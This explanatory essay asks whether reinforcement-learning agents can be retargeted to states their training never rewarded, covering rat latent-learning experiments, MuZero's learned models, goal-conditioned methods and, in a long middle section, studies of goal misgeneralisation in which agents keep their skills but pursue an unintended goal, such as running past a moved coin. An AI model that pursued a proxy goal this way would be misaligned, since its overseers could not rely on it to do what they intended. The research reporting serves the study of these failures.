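# Can a trained agent reach states its training never rewarded?

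## What would count as reaching a state that training never rewarded?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The score usually covers only a small part of what can happen in the agent's world. For example, a robot might earn points for reaching the kitchen but none for reaching the cellar. In learning to reach the kitchen, it may still learn to move, steer around furniture and predict where a door leads, and these skills would also help it reach the cellar. How well such skills carry over affects how easily people can give a trained agent new work. It also matters for safety, because an agent whose skills work for almost any goal can do more harm if it ends up with a bad one.

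### A house with four rooms

Suppose the robot lives in a house with four rooms in a row, from west to east: kitchen, hall, study and cellar. The room it is in is its state. Its actions are to move west or east, and each move produces a transition from one state to the next. In most real environments, transitions involve some randomness, for example because wheels slip. After each move the robot receives a number called the reward, which is 1 for entering the kitchen, where the run ends, and 0 otherwise.

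The robot's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to its next action. In modern agents, this is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, say 0.9, for each step of delay. The value function gives the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. For a robot that always heads west, the value is 1 in the hall, 0.9 in the study and 0.81 in the cellar.

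Entering the hall earns no reward, but the hall has a high value because it is next to the kitchen, and a trained robot that starts in the study always walks into it. The hall is an unrewarded state, meaning one that training never rewarded reaching and never presented as a goal. Reaching it is unremarkable because it is on the way to the kitchen. The cellar is a harder case because the trained policy leads away from it. Getting the robot there requires retargeting, which means making a trained agent pursue a different goal through a new input, an edit to its internals or further training.

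A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which are the multipliers in that arithmetic. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes anew for each input. Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what information the activations carry. They record the activations in many situations where they already know the answer to some question, such as which room the robot is in, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the answer. If the probe also predicts well in new situations, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it to choose an action.

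Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a new objective or new data, which changes its weights. It can bring out a skill the network already had or teach it a new one, and the resulting behaviour may look the same either way. The main clue to which happened is how much training the behaviour took compared with how much a network trained from scratch needs.

### Presence, use and search

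The claim that the robot "could" go to the cellar may mean any of three things. The first is that the agent has the knowledge needed to get there. The second is that some input, edit or retraining would make the agent use that knowledge. The third, and most ambitious, is that the agent finds its route with a search process separate from its goal, so that an engineer could change the goal without changing the process.

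The network may not even contain the relevant information. A robot that earns its reward by always going west doesn't need to tell the rooms apart, so its network may hold nothing about the cellar.

A network can also hold knowledge that it fails to use. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 4,096 small codebooks, each pairing 40 input symbols with output symbols. The training text included every codebook in full and exercises in encoding strings, but for some codebooks the exercises left out certain pairs. The trained network could recite the omitted pairs when it saw the codebook's name, and it could encode with them when the codebook was in its input. But when it had to encode with them from memory, it scored close to zero.

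A second network had relevant earlier documents in its input during both training and testing, and it did very well on the same strings. So whether an agent "can use" what it has learned depends on which intervention one tries. This intervention also supplies the information again in the input, so the result is only weak evidence about whether anything could have retrieved the pairs from the weights.

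Use without search is easiest to see in the successor representation, a method that Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, apply to rats in mazes. The agent learns a table M(s, s′, a): the expected number of future visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The table contains no rewards. To get the long-run worth of an action, the agent multiplies the table by whatever the rewards R happen to be:

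Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′), summed over all states s′.

Suppose the robot wanders the house at random, without ending its runs in the kitchen, until it has filled in the table for γ = 0.9. From the hall, going east leads to 1.77 expected discounted visits to the cellar, and going west leads to 1.20. If the cellar is then given a reward of 1 and every other room 0, these numbers become the values of the two actions, so the robot goes east. In the study, the values are 2.59 for east and 1.34 for west, so it goes east again and reaches the cellar. It chooses each action by looking up the results of its earlier wandering and weighting them by the new reward, without comparing possible routes.

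The shortcut depends on how the robot behaved while filling in the table. Suppose it always headed west and its runs ended in the kitchen. From the hall, the entries for the cellar are then zero for both actions, so a reward in the cellar gives the robot no reason to turn east. A search process with a list of adjoining rooms would still find the way. Both systems accept a new goal without retraining, so an observer who sees one succeed can't tell which it is. The same difficulty applies to claims that trained networks contain general-purpose search, a process that accepts any goal from a wide class and finds actions that achieve it.

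### Rats in a maze without food

Psychologists ran controlled experiments on a version of this question almost a century ago. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes the dominant theory of the time, which held that animals learn links between stimuli and responses. In Clark Hull's account, a link grows stronger when the response reduces a drive such as hunger. Edward Tolman thought animals instead learn what leads to what and act on those expectations. If Tolman was right, a rat should be able to learn a maze with no food in it. Hugh Blodgett introduced this idea, called latent learning, in 1929, and Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known experiment in 1930.

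Experimenters ran three groups of rats through a difficult maze, day after day, and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end from the first day, another never found any, and the third found food only from day 11 (Ormrod, 2008, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*). The error curves in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure, cover 17 days. The always-fed rats' errors fell steadily, while the never-fed rats improved only a little. The late-fed rats improved dramatically on day 12, after a single day with food. They caught up with the always-fed group and, as Ormrod notes, went on to do better.

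The natural reading is that the rats had been learning the maze all along, and the food gave them a reason to show it. That would establish presence and use, with the new reward as the intervention, but not search, because a rat with something like the successor table would behave in much the same way without searching.

A rival explanation is that the rats were rewarded even without food. The never-fed rats did improve a little, and *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, attributes this to the small reward of getting out of the maze at the end, which the design could not remove. If so, the goal box was never an unrewarded state. Ten days of weak reward could have built up the right turns as habits, and the food could then have made the rats more motivated to perform them. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks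 and identified two persistent errors, the claim that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement and the claim that behavioural theories could not account for the results.

The reward of leaving the maze probably doesn't explain all of the learning, though. Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment by Karn and Munn in which one group of rats explored a maze for five days, with each trial ending at the empty spot where food would later appear. A second group explored for as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. The first group later learned fastest, which fits the idea that leaving the maze is a reward. But the second group, whose exits weren't tied to the future food site, still learned faster than rats that had not explored at all.

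Even the advantage of the first set may need no hidden reward. Menezes and colleagues simulated the comparison with agents that explored for 50 trials at exactly zero reward, and the agents whose trials ended at the future reward site again did best. A successor table depends on where the agent has spent its time, and these agents had spent more of it near the right place. (The simulation also replayed the step from the goal to itself, to mimic rats sitting in the goal box, so it gave that site some extra weight by design.)

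A related experiment more clearly rules out a single habit of running to the exit as the explanation. As Lampinen and colleagues describe it, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they came across in a maze. Later, when they were hungry or thirsty, they headed quickly for whichever they needed.

Tolman's larger claim, that rats carry a map from which they can work out new routes, has weaker support. In an experiment Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published in 1946, rats learned a roundabout path to food, found it blocked, and had to choose among 18 other alleys. According to Ormrod, by far the most common choice was the alley that pointed towards the food. But the only lamp in the room stood behind the food during training, so a rat that ran towards the light might have made a similar choice. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat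 the experiment, finds that it replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcutting.

### What a fair test needs

The rat experiments show most of what can go wrong. Some of these problems are easier to fix with artificial agents, because the experimenter sets the reward and can make it exactly zero. The test targets must never have been goals in training, whether set by reward or by instruction. Lampinen and colleagues built a test of this kind from gridworld mazes, each with 20 objects. Their agents had goal-conditioned policies, which take a description of the goal as an extra input. In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training and 5 never did, although the agents often passed them. The five differed from maze to maze, so an agent could have learned what "go to the red sphere" means in other mazes without ever being given that goal in the maze where it was tested.

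An agent can also reach a state by luck. A robot that picks its moves at random in the four-room house will get from the hall to the cellar within 20 steps about 94% of the time, so a trained robot with the same success rate under that limit would be doing no better than chance. With a limit of two steps, the random robot succeeds only one time in four. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their agents could find some of the five objects just by exploring, which is why scores in the mazes did not fall to near zero as they had with the codebooks. A good baseline includes both random movement and the trained agent without the new goal, since its old route may pass through the target, as the route to the kitchen passes through the hall.

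A success rate also needs an upper benchmark, ideally the success rate of an agent trained directly on the same targets. Both agents should have had the same amount of practice, which is easy to overlook. Tolman and Honzik compared their late-fed rats with always-fed rats, and by day 12 both groups had run the maze equally often. In the simulations of Menezes and colleagues, the agents that explored first beat the agents that had rewards from the outset, but they had also had 50 more trials in the maze.

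In the gridworld, the closest comparison for performance on the five untrained objects is the score on the 15 trained goals from new starting points. Agents that could draw on relevant earlier episodes did significantly better on the untrained objects than agents that could not, but still far worse than on the trained ones. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that AI systems mostly lack latent learning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models show it, so the failure may not extend to every system or task.

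The number of targets also matters. Tolman and Honzik's maze had one goal box, and reaching it can't show that the rats could have gone anywhere else on demand. An experimenter who tries fifty targets and describes only the one that worked has shown even less. In a better test, the experimenter fixes the list of targets in advance and reports what share of them the agent reaches.

Finally, a state that the agent visited without reward is a different kind of target from one that it never visited. The rats had been in the goal box many times before they found food there, and the gridworld agents had walked past the five objects. Those tests measure whether an agent can reuse its own experience for a new purpose. If the house also had an attic that stayed locked throughout training, the robot would have no experience of it to reuse and would have to infer what is there from what it knows of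 other rooms. Failure to reach the attic would be little evidence about whether the robot could find the cellar. The distinction is less clear in rich environments. An agent that sees through a camera almost never gets exactly the same image twice, so an experimenter has to decide beforehand which differences make a state new.

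## What does an agent trained on a single reward learn about the rest of its world?

Like the robot that always goes west, an agent trained on a single reward may learn little that doesn't help it earn that reward. Even an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of its environment can predict every reward correctly and still be wrong about where its actions lead.

### A grid with one goal

Suppose a robot moves on an open grid with four rows and four columns. It can move up, down, left or right, and if it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the top-right corner, where the run ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. From a cell d moves from that corner, the highest discounted reward it can earn is 0.9^(d − 1). The bottom-left corner is six moves away, so its value is 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

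From the bottom-left corner, moving up and moving right both leave the robot five moves from the goal, so both have a value of 0.9^5. Someone who knew only these values couldn't work out which move leads to which cell, because a model of the grid with the two destinations swapped would give the same values. The sixteen cells have only seven different values, one for each distance from the goal, from zero to six. The top-left and bottom-right corners are at opposite ends of the grid, but both have a value of 0.81.

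The robot could discover the swap by making a poor move. If it goes up and then left, it bumps into the wall and is still five moves from the goal. In the swapped model, the same two actions take it right and then back to the start, six moves from the goal. But a robot that has learned to head for the goal rarely moves like this, so it collects little data that would correct the error.

A second task puts the reward in the top-left corner instead. In this task, moving up from the bottom-left corner has a value of 0.81 and moving right 0.66, so the two moves are no longer interchangeable. The table gives each cell's distance to the top-right corner, followed by its distance to the top-left corner.

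| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (top) | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row 2 | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row 3 | 5, 2 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Row 4 (bottom) | 6, 3 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 3, 6 |

No pair appears twice, so the two values identify every cell. The sum of the distances depends only on the row, and the difference only on the column. Two values are enough here because each move leads to exactly one cell. If the robot's wheels sometimes slipped, the model would need a probability for each possible destination, and two average values would usually be too few to determine them all.

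### Models that predict only rewards and values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general definition of what the swapped model gets right. A model here consists of predicted rewards r and predicted probabilities for the next state s′. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. The model then gives an updated number for each state s, called the Bellman update:

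(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where E stands for the average over the actions a that π chooses and the next states that the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

On the grid, if the set contains only the value function for the top-right goal, the swapped model is value equivalent to the true one under every policy, because it only exchanges two cells with the same value. That equivalence no longer holds if the set also includes the value function for the top-left goal.

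Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. They also bound how fast this happens. Suppose the rewards are known and there are |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions, with no policy or function redundant given the others. The number of quantities in the model that can still vary is then at most

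|S| (|S||A| − mk).

This bound reaches zero when m = |A| and k = |S|, which on the grid means 4 policies and 16 functions. Without any such constraint, a model of the grid with random moves has 960 free quantities. With two value functions, the bound is still 896.

Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, since an agent with limited capacity shouldn't use that capacity on details that don't affect its task. But the freedom is a problem when we want to send the agent to an unrewarded state, because the new goal may depend on details the agent left out.

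The best-known system built along these lines is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Without being given the rules, it matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record across 57 Atari video games. MuZero learns three functions. The first turns what the agent observes into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers. The second predicts the next hidden state and the reward from a hidden state and an action. The third predicts a hidden state's value and which actions look promising.

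To choose a move, MuZero tries out many action sequences inside this model. The procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, spends most of its effort on the actions that look best so far, and MuZero favours the move it has tried most often. During training, the system takes a stretch of real experience, runs its model forward for five steps on the actions the agent actually took, and adds up the errors:

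loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights, summed over steps 0 to 5.

The reward target is the reward the agent received. In Atari, the value target is the reward it collected over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward that would follow. In board games, the value target is the game's final result. The policy target is the share of the search devoted to each action.

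The loss doesn't compare the model's hidden state with the next real observation. Training therefore pushes the model to keep only information that helps it predict rewards, values and search results along the action sequences in the data. The model can discard everything else, such as the contents of a room that never affects the score. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

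A model that is free to discard a fact may still keep it. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) examined what MuZero keeps by training a separate network to reconstruct the screen from its hidden states. In the game Chaser, the network could recover the precise position of the player's character from the hidden state for the current moment, but not from the hidden states MuZero predicted for later steps. When they also trained MuZero itself to reconstruct the screen, its predictions kept track of the character several steps ahead. This was a visual comparison in two games, so it doesn't show how common such losses are. Still, an agent would need to predict its own position to pursue almost any new goal.

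### Planning away from familiar behaviour

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurate MuZero's learned model is when the agent departs from its usual behaviour. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land safely, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They used versions without randomness, so a given sequence of actions from a given state always earned the same total reward, which they could compare with the model's prediction.

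For the agent's own behaviour, the model's predictions over a few steps were almost exact. Errors grew with the number of steps predicted, which went up to ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The researchers also ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three games and at different stages of training.

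The researchers also used each agent's model to evaluate policies from other points in that agent's training. Each model was most accurate for the policy that the agent followed at the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the policies that the agent learned later. That limits planning even for the original reward, since a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

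In the most direct test, He and colleagues ran MuZero's search without its learned policy or value estimates. The search normally starts from the actions that the policy network suggests. They replaced these suggestions with a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising at the start. They also replaced the value estimates at the end of each simulated path with random play inside the model, so that the result depended more on the model itself. In Cart Pole this search partly worked, but it did much worse than the same search with the game's true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

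When the policy network guided the search again, planning with the learned model did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, the simulated paths had smaller errors when the policy guided the search than when the search used the uniform prior.

These experiments tested unfamiliar policies under the old reward, not new goals. The errors were in predicted reward, so a hidden state might still track the spacecraft correctly where the reward prediction was wrong. But a route to an unrewarded state will often include actions the agent seldom takes, and the model was least accurate for those. I would be surprised if one of these agents could plan well for a new reward with its existing model, but He and colleagues did not test this.

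A more accurate model would not be enough by itself. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman, and tested them on new mazes. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to about 125 simulations per move, but beyond that they dropped sharply. Searching with the game's own simulator, which makes no errors, helped more, but scores still levelled off far below what an agent trained directly on the new mazes would reach.

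The search still depended on value and policy networks that had learned from the old mazes. Hamrick and colleagues saw the same weakness when they switched to breadth-first search, which tries all actions evenly. Performance collapsed even with the true simulator and in familiar environments, probably because the value network is unreliable for states the agent rarely visits. The problem would be worse with a new goal, because the old value network measures progress towards the old one.

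### New levels and new tasks

Anand and colleagues compared new levels, where the layout or appearance changes but the same things earn reward, with new tasks, where the world stays the same but the reward changes. New tasks are closer to asking an agent to reach a state its training never rewarded.

Procgen is a set of 16 video games that generate their levels automatically, so agents can be tested on levels they have not seen. After training on 500 levels of each game, MuZero averaged 0.50 on unseen levels, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). A similar agent without a model or planning scored 0.36. MuZero's score rose to 0.64 when it was also trained to predict its own future hidden states. Learning more about the world than the reward required was useful even though the reward had not changed.

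The experiments on new tasks used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm does things like pushing an object or picking it up. Agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks and were then scored on how often they succeeded at new ones with no further training.

| Agent | 10 training tasks | New tasks after 10 | 45 training tasks | New tasks after 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 77.2% | 17.7% |
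| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 97.8% | 25.0% | 74.9% | 18.5% |
| Similar agent without planning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 55.9% | 10.8% |

Every agent's success rate fell steeply on the new tasks. Planning helped, but reconstructing images made almost no difference. These agents had practised many tasks, so an agent trained on only one reward might do even worse.

The agents had to work out what the new task was with a memory of only 15 frames, so the drop doesn't show that they lacked the necessary knowledge. Anand and colleagues suggest this difficulty as one possible cause. They also suspect that the training data covered too little of the world and that the model gave too much weight to features that mattered for the old tasks. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Further training on the new tasks brought MuZero to 94.1% and 76.7%, more efficiently than training from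 scratch, though the researchers call the transfer weak.

### Where agents go when the reward moves

Another way to find out what an agent has learned is to move the reward and watch where the agent goes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with model-free agents, which are neither given a model of their environment nor explicitly taught one. In the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

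This is goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The same thing happened in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese that had always been in the upper right corner. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still found its way to the corner. (Other researchers later edited the activations of a maze agent like this one to change where it went.)

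In a third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying. Picking up a key had never earned a reward, so the agent was seeking out an unrewarded state, though one that had been useful in training because keys opened chests.

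The CoinRun agent's policy and critic learned different targets, so reaching the end of the level does not describe the goal of the whole agent. The critic, a second network that estimated the value of each state, gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the policy kept going right and passed through it all 114 times that the agent got there. An engineer trying to find and replace one stored goal would have had at least two candidates.

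Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found similar behaviour in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This doesn't count as goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills had failed.

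Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally define an agent as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little tuning, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. Watching an agent run to the wrong place doesn't test this, because the definition concerns what the agent could do after tuning.

### How much variety changes the target

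Even a little more variety in training can change where the agent goes. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and their agent learned to go to coins anywhere in the level.

The maze agent's reliance on location was harder to train away. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged it. The agent found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

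Longer runs can also add variety. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In longer runs, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps had also experienced steps without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

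More recent work shows that the proportion needed depends on the game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three simple maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal differed from the easier substitute. With ordinary training, agents needed such levels to make up about 10% of the total when the cheese was usually in a corner, and also in a version of keys and chests. When the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough.

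They also prove that ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place if these levels are rare enough. An agent that fails on all of them loses very little of its average score, so training that gets close to the best score may stop there. Their remedy is to train more on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods they tried worked when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 did, but it needed to know the best possible score for every level. With estimated scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game.

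One of their tests comes close to measuring how many places an agent can reach. They kept the walls and the starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. With more varied levels or better training methods, the agents reached the cheese in a larger share of the positions, rather than switching all at once from the corner to the cheese. Testing only one position could have made many of these agents look like a complete success or a complete failure.

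### Which new things an agent pursues

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The choice alone is little evidence of skill. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 follow-up that used small mazes without dead ends, notes that even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out.

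Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24, with 100 runs per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that none of the agents had seen.

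The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often. The agents tended to go for objects that shared features with their training goals. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, so the preference probably depends on the objects and training set-up. Agents that had moved on to a second goal still favoured features of the first.

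A simple formula captured much of this. It treats an object's value to the agent as the sum of the values of its features, and each round of training raises the value of other objects according to how much they resemble the goal. Brown and Young fitted the formula to agents with one round of training, and it also predicted the choices of agents with two. They trained only one agent per training history, all in one kind of maze, so the details may not hold for other agents or mazes.

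These agents reached objects that training had never rewarded, but their training history and the objects' features determined which ones they pursued. The experimenter could offer a choice of objects but had no way to tell an agent which one to take.

### Why the wrong target is weak evidence

The same limitation applies to the agents that ran to the end of the level or the corner of the maze. Their behavior shows that an agent can keep its skills even when it doesn't pursue the intended goal, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those skills would help it reach a target someone else chose.

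Both agents went to places where they had been rewarded in training. The CoinRun agent had collected its reward at the right-hand end throughout training, and the maze agent had collected its cheese in the corner. The robot that always goes west walks just as competently to the kitchen, but that doesn't suggest it could find the cellar.

The maze agent's success implies that its behaviour contains a good deal of information about each new maze. Each maze has exactly one route between any two cells, so if an agent could reach the corner from every cell, its first moves from all the cells would trace every open passage. Someone who recorded those moves could draw a complete map and plan a route to anywhere, although the agent itself might still be able to go only to the corner. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can reach many goals. On the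 open grid, moving up or right is a good choice from most cells, so an agent's choices there reveal much less about where each move leads.

The agents with more varied training are better evidence. Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agent trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level, but then went to coins in the other four fifths. Those coins were roughly on its way to the right, so this was an easier test than sending it somewhere it would normally avoid. Even so, the experimenter could now choose where the agent went by moving the coin.

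## Can an agent trained on many goals reach new ones?

Moving the coin works only for an agent that has learned to go to coins. A more flexible approach is to train the agent on many goals, with a description of the current goal as an input. These agents often reach goals they were never given in training, provided they have already experienced the places along the way. Success tends to fall as the route gets longer, and some methods fail completely when no single run in their training data covers the whole route.

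### One function for every goal

A goal-conditioned policy can take goals in several forms. People usually state goals for language-model agents in words, but a robot's goal is more often a position or a complete state, such as an arrangement of blocks on a table.

The value function can take the goal as an input, along with the state. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) defines it as V(s, g), the discounted reward an agent can expect from state s when the only reward is for entering g. In the four-room house, with a discount factor of 0.9, V(study, cellar) is 1 and V(kitchen, cellar) is 0.81.

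These values form a table with a row for every state and a column for every goal. An agent with a single reward learns one column. To fill in the rest, Schaul and colleagues gave each state a short list of numbers φ(s), called an embedding, and each goal another, ψ(g). The estimated value is their dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g).

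If short embeddings reproduce the known entries, they also give estimates for the missing ones. The agent can then estimate a value for a state and a goal that never occurred together in training.

### Learning from a failed run

An agent that earns a reward only at its goal learns very little until it gets there. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that lets the agent learn from failures as well.

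Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, has to reach the cellar, and runs out of time in the study. In their scheme a move earns 0 if it ends at the goal and −1 otherwise, so both of the robot's moves earned −1. The algorithm stores these moves with the original goal. It then stores copies of them with a different goal, one the robot did reach, and recalculates the rewards:

| Move | Goal: cellar (original) | Goal: study | Goal: hall |
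|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hall | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hall to study | −1 | 0 | not used |

The run succeeded as an attempt to reach the study. The relabelled moves are valid data because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not where those actions lead. The learning algorithm only has to be able to learn from actions the robot took for another goal.

The simplest version relabels each run with its final state. According to *ACDER* (2020), a later paper on the same problem, it works best to give each move four or eight extra goals, drawn at random from the states that follow it in the same run.

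Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the method on a row of switches. The agent flips one switch at a time to match a random target pattern. A standard algorithm could solve this for up to 13 switches, and the same algorithm with relabelling easily solved it for 50.

Relabelling can turn any state the agent visits into a training goal. If the robot ever entered the cellar, the cellar may have served as a goal even if nobody asked the robot to go there, and it would then no longer count as an unrewarded state. With relabelling, the same would have been true of the five gridworld objects that Lampinen and colleagues never used as goals, since their agents often passed them. A strict test must therefore keep its targets out of both the relabelling and the instructions.

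### Learning which states lead to which

Contrastive reinforcement learning needs no reward. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a critic to recognise which states tend to follow which actions. The critic embeds a state and action together as φ(s, a) and a possible goal as ψ(g).

For each training example, the algorithm picks a state and action from a stored run, then a later state g from the same run, with nearer states more likely. It collects N such pairs, and the critic has to work out which state and action came before each g. One common form of the loss is

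loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) · ψ(gᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(sⱼ, aⱼ) · ψ(gᵢ)) ].

The fraction is the probability the critic gives to the correct match. With two pairs and all similarities equal, this probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the correct matches have a similarity of 1 and the wrong ones 0, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Training therefore pulls the embeddings of correct matches together and pushes those of wrong ones apart.

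With enough data and a flexible enough network, the similarity approaches

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ],

where p(g | s, a) is the chance of drawing g as the later state after action a in state s, and p(g) is the chance of drawing it from the data as a whole. If the robot is in the study twice as often after going east from the hall as it is in general, the similarity should be log 2, or about 0.69. The policy learns to choose actions with a high similarity to the goal.

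These are the chances under the behaviour that produced the data. If the robot moved slowly on its way to the cellar, the critic learns how likely a slow robot is to get there. An agent can improve on this if it keeps practising, because its better policy produces better data, but not if it learns from a fixed set of recordings.

### Goals between familiar ones

An agent reaches new goals most easily when they lie between goals it has practised. Schaul and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld with deadly lava, using a random half of the states as training goals and the other half for testing. They gave the network the correct values for the training goals, so the experiment measured generalisation rather than trial-and-error learning. The network's value estimates for the untrained goals were good enough to produce useful policies.

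The 50 switches are a more extreme example because they have about 10^15 possible patterns. The agent can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of them, so almost every test goal must have been new. But the same rule, flipping any switch that differs from the target, works for every pattern.

Goals are harder to reach when their parts interact. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 85 datasets for agents that learn to reach goals from recordings alone, without practising. It tests six methods on five pairs of starting state and goal for each task. One task is the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button changes its colour and those of its neighbours. The recordings show a robot arm pressing buttons at random, and the agent has to produce a given pattern.

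On a grid of 3 by 3 buttons, which has 512 patterns, the best method succeeded 95% of the time. On grids of 4 by 4, 4 by 5 and 4 by 6, it succeeded 26%, 14% and 12% of the time. The largest grid has nearly 17 million patterns, so most of its goals won't be in the recordings. But the larger puzzles also take more presses, so new patterns may not be the only cause of the drop.

### Goals that require joining separate runs

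Sometimes the agent has seen every part of a route, but never in one run. Suppose the robot has two recordings, one of a trip from the kitchen to the study and one of a trip from the study to the cellar. An algorithm that updates each value estimate using other estimates can join the two routes. It estimates the value of a move as the reward plus 0.9 times the best value available from the next state.

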